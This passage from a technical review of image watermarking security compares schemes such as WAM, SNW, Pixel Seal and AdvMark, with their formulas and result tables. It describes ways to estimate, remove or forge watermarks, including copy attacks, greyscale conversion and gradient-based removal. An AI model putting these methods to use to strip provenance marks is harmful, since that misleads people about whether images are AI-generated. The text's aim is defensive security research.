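*Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) also treats such collisions as a threat. Its in-generation design combines a perceptual hash with a fuzzy commitment, a cryptographic method that locks a value so that only a close match to the original data can unlock it. Any such scheme must tolerate close matches, because compression slightly changes the image's features.

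### Binding does not prevent removal

To remove a mark, an attacker only has to corrupt enough of its bits, and applying XOR with the image's code does not repair them. Binding makes removal slightly easier, because changes in the code add to the decoder's errors. MBRS's detector normally tolerates about 35% wrong bits, but if 4.2% of the code bits have changed, it misses the mark once about 33% of the embedded bits are wrong.

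*IRIS* (2026) describes MetaSeal, a stronger form of binding that computes a cryptographic signature from the finished image and embeds it as a post-hoc mark. A forger can't sign a new picture without the owner's key, but someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph only has to make the signature unreadable.

### The case for a secret key

CoverLock and the neural schemes it protects have no key, so anyone with the software can study how the mark works. In *Neural Watermarking* (2026), Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues examined one such scheme, the Watermark Anything Model (WAM), which embeds 32 bits and can locate the marked parts of a picture.

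They estimated WAM's mark from a single image, without using the encoder or decoder. Subtracting the estimate from other images with the same message left about 20% of them detectable, at a PSNR of around 35 dB relative to the marked image. Adding the estimate to clean images made the detector find a mark in all of them, at 45.6 dB. The forgeries were much closer to their originals than WAM's own marked images, which averaged about 36.9 dB. These detection rates use WAM's rule, which reports a mark when at least 7% of the pixels look marked. The rates don't measure how often the copied message was correct.

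The mark was easy to estimate because it is nearly periodic and almost all of it lies in one mixture of red, green and blue. A periodic pattern produces a few sharp peaks in the frequency spectrum, and little in natural content resembles them. Tarhini and colleagues needed only a Wiener filter, a type attackers used around 2000, to bring out the peaks. Converting marked pictures to greyscale removed the colour differences that carried the mark, so detection fell from 100% to 0%.

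Tarhini and colleagues argue that training produced this repeating pattern because the developers asked for robustness and a way to locate the mark, but not for secrecy. A repeating pattern meets the first two requirements well. A secret key could make the pattern different for each owner, so that studying the public software would no longer reveal it. But they warn that a key isn't enough by itself. Some earlier schemes hide the mark along a secret direction in a neural network's output, and attackers can still remove or copy it because that output has relatively few dimensions.

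### SNW: a neural watermark with a key

Gesny and Giboulot designed Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW) to add a key to a modern neural scheme. In a typical scheme, the decoder reduces the image to a vector of $L$ numbers, and a last layer converts this vector into bits. Keeping that layer secret gives little protection, because an attacker with the encoder can mark $L+1$ images with messages of his choice, compute their vectors and solve linear equations for the layer.

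SNW has no such layer. Its key is a matrix $U$ with $L$ rows and one column for each of the $C$ message bits. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. To embed a message $c$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, the encoder writes the direction

$$v=\alpha\,\frac{Uc}{\sqrt C}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;q$$

into the picture, where $q$ is a random direction perpendicular to all the columns of $U$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the mark carries the message. The decoder recovers an approximation of $v$ and multiplies it by $U^{\top}$. This cancels $q$ and leaves a multiple of $c$, so the signs give the bits. With a wrong key, the bits should look random.

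Gesny and Giboulot define security in terms of what an attacker can learn about the key. Eve has the whole system except $U$, and she collects $N$ marked images without knowing their messages. From the decoder's vectors she estimates the key, then uses her estimate to write a particular user's message into a new image. The system is secure for $N$ images if

$$\mathbb E\big[P(\text{Eve's image decodes to } c)\big]\le\mathbb E\big[P(\text{an unmarked image decodes to } c)\big],$$

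where the averages run over images, messages and keys. In other words, the $N$ images must not help her at all.

They proved that SNW can meet this standard against principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the direction that the encoder wrote and the one that the decoder recovers. The variance along each direction used by the message, and along each of the other directions, is

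$$\lambda_1=\frac{\rho^2\alpha^2}{C}+\frac{1-\rho^2}{L},\qquad \lambda_2=\frac{\rho^2(1-\alpha^2)}{L-C}+\frac{1-\rho^2}{L}.$$

If $\alpha^2=C/L$, both equal $1/L$. The marked images then vary equally in all directions, and the analysis has nothing to find.

A short message makes this security expensive. The decoder reads each bit correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac LC}\right),$$

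where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a 256-bit message in 768 dimensions, two thirds of the mark's energy has to go into the random part. With $\rho=0.8$, bit accuracy falls from 99% to 91%. If the message has as many bits as there are dimensions, $\alpha$ is 1 and the security costs nothing, so Gesny and Giboulot used 768 bits in their experiments.

The proof covers only attacks that use variances and correlations. A message of independent $+1$s and $-1$s leaves other statistical traces, which a more elaborate analysis might detect. The definition also assumes Eve doesn't know the messages in the images she collects. If she knew enough of them, she could set up linear equations for the key, much as an attacker can for a secret last layer.

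### Key secrecy and adversarial robustness

Gesny and Giboulot distinguish the secrecy of the key from adversarial robustness, which is the decoder's resistance to small changes in the pixels. A scheme can be strong in one and weak in the other. A stolen key lets an attacker write any message into any picture, whereas an adversarial edit usually achieves one result on one picture and may not transfer to others.

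They measured how much the decoders magnify small pixel changes. In the worst direction, the output moved about 1,079 times as far as the pixels for Pixel Seal, 595 times for Video Seal and 120 times for TrustMark. This magnification is 1 by design for the keyed scheme Broken-Arrows, which the preference model had failed to erase. But the numbers don't reliably rank the neural schemes, because the size of the edit needed to cause a wrong verdict also depends on the scale of each decoder's output. The measurements don't include SNW, which uses Pixel Seal's architecture and has no limit on its magnification.

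A key also doesn't prevent copying, as the copy attack showed in 2000. Gesny and Giboulot pasted exact residuals from SNW images onto other pictures, and before any further training the keyed decoder still read about 70% of the 768 bits correctly, well above the 59% needed for detection at a false positive rate of one in a million.

They then followed the advice to train the decoder against copies. In a last stage of training, they took the residual $w_i$ from one image, added it to another image $x_j$ and penalised

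$$\big(g(x_j+w_i)\cdot v_i\big)^2,$$

where $g$ gives the decoder's vector and $v_i$ is the direction in the copied mark. This penalty is zero when the decoder's output is perpendicular to $v_i$, so the copied message has no influence on the bits. After this training, copies carried practically no information, and SNW read its own marks as well as before.

The test used exact residuals from 200 images, which should be harder to reject than an attacker's estimates. It did not include an attacker who has the encoder. Under Gesny and Giboulot's conditions, Eve could apparently read the direction $v$ from a user's picture and use the encoder to write it into a new one. She would not need the key or a copied residual, and the new mark would fit the new picture.

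### Pixel Seal and the preference-model attack

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) comes from a Meta team that includes every Meta researcher who worked on the preference-model attack. The paper describes its method as adversarial-only training, but the adversary is a second network that learns to tell marked images from clean ones, not an attacker. The encoder learns to fool this network so that people won't notice the mark. The team tested the scheme against changes of brightness and colour, compression, cropping and combinations of these. Although the paper appeared two months after the advice to train decoders against copies, it contains no tests against forgery or gradient attacks.

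Gesny and Giboulot report both kinds of test. They measure capacity, the number of message bits that an ideal error-correcting code could transmit without errors. The table compares marks in unattacked images, marks after 50 and 100 gradient steps with the preference model, and exact residuals copied to new images.

| Scheme | Unattacked | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Copied mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
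| Pixel Seal | 241 bits | 136 bits | 72 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Video Seal | 226 bits | 99 bits | 49 bits | 0.6 bits |
| TrustMark | 63 bits | 19 bits | 8 bits | 5.9 bits |
| SNW, trained against copies | 685 bits | 240 bits | 107 bits | 0.2 bits |

Pixel Seal's copied marks were almost unreadable, although it had not been trained to resist copying. Video Seal's capacity of 0.6 bits is harder to explain. It corresponds to matching about 53% of the bits, but in the 2025 tests the preference model's copies of Video Seal marks matched 83%, as did exact residuals taken from a grey image. Mark strength probably doesn't explain the gap, because Gesny and Giboulot's standard setting of 48 dB was stronger than the grey-image residuals, which averaged 52.9 dB. The two groups may have tested different versions of Video Seal, since Meta has released more than one. They also processed the decoder's outputs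 differently.

The removal attack weakened every scheme. SNW kept the most capacity after 100 steps because it started with far more, but it lost a larger share of its capacity than Pixel Seal did. The capacities after 100 steps correspond to bit accuracies of roughly 80% for Pixel Seal, 75% for Video Seal, 72% for SNW and 66% for TrustMark. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, only the average TrustMark image would escape detection. However, Gesny and Giboulot stopped at 100 steps, while the original attack used up to 500.

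### Adversarial training against removal

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, tried to make marks harder to remove by training against attacks. The usual approach trains the encoder and decoder together on attacked images, but this can make the decoder worse at reading unattacked ones. Their method, AdvMark, mostly leaves the decoder alone and works in two stages:

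1. The training program uses the decoder's gradient to find a small edit that makes about half the bits wrong. It then adjusts the encoder so that its marked images still decode correctly after such an edit. It updates the decoder only if bit accuracy stays below 95%.
2. When the owner marks a picture, the program improves that particular image by following the gradient with respect to its pixels. Each step makes the mark easier to read after compression, noise, blur, a change of brightness or regeneration by a diffusion model. The program stops if the PSNR would fall below 36 dB.

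In the second stage, the defender therefore uses the same technique as the attackers, but with exact access to the decoder.

Chen and colleagues tested AdvMark against ordinary distortions, regeneration, the decoder-gradient attack by Jiang and colleagues, an attack that uses a surrogate classifier, and one that only queries the detector. The table gives the share of bits read correctly on one collection of photographs. They built AdvMark on the MBRS scheme and, for comparison, trained MBRS against the attacks in the usual way.

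| Attack | MBRS | VINE | AdvMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Four distortions combined | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| Regeneration | 70% | 74% | 87% |
| Decoder gradient | 82% | 51% | 98% |
| Surrogate classifier | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Detector queries | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The query attack, also from Jiang and colleagues, always succeeds because it keeps only images that the detector rejects. AdvMark only makes the resulting image much worse.

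These figures are for a 30-bit message and a detection threshold of 75%, which about one in 380 unmarked images would pass. To limit false positives to one in a million, a 30-bit detector must match 28 bits, but the 87% left after regeneration is only about 26. A 100-bit version kept 93% of its bits after regeneration, well above the 74% required at the same false positive rate.

Chen and colleagues did not test the preference model or any kind of forgery. AdvMark starts from MBRS, whose marks are very easy to copy, and nothing in its training discourages copying.

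Such training also has limits against removal. AdvMark's first stage trains against edits of up to 20 grey levels per pixel value. Its marked images have a PSNR of 37 dB, so they typically differ from the clean originals by less than 4 levels. Unless the mark changes some pixels by more than 20 levels, restoring the clean original is one of the edits that AdvMark is supposed to withstand, and any working detector classifies the original as unmarked. The 98% in the table therefore means that the gradient attack rarely found a successful edit, even though one almost certainly existed.
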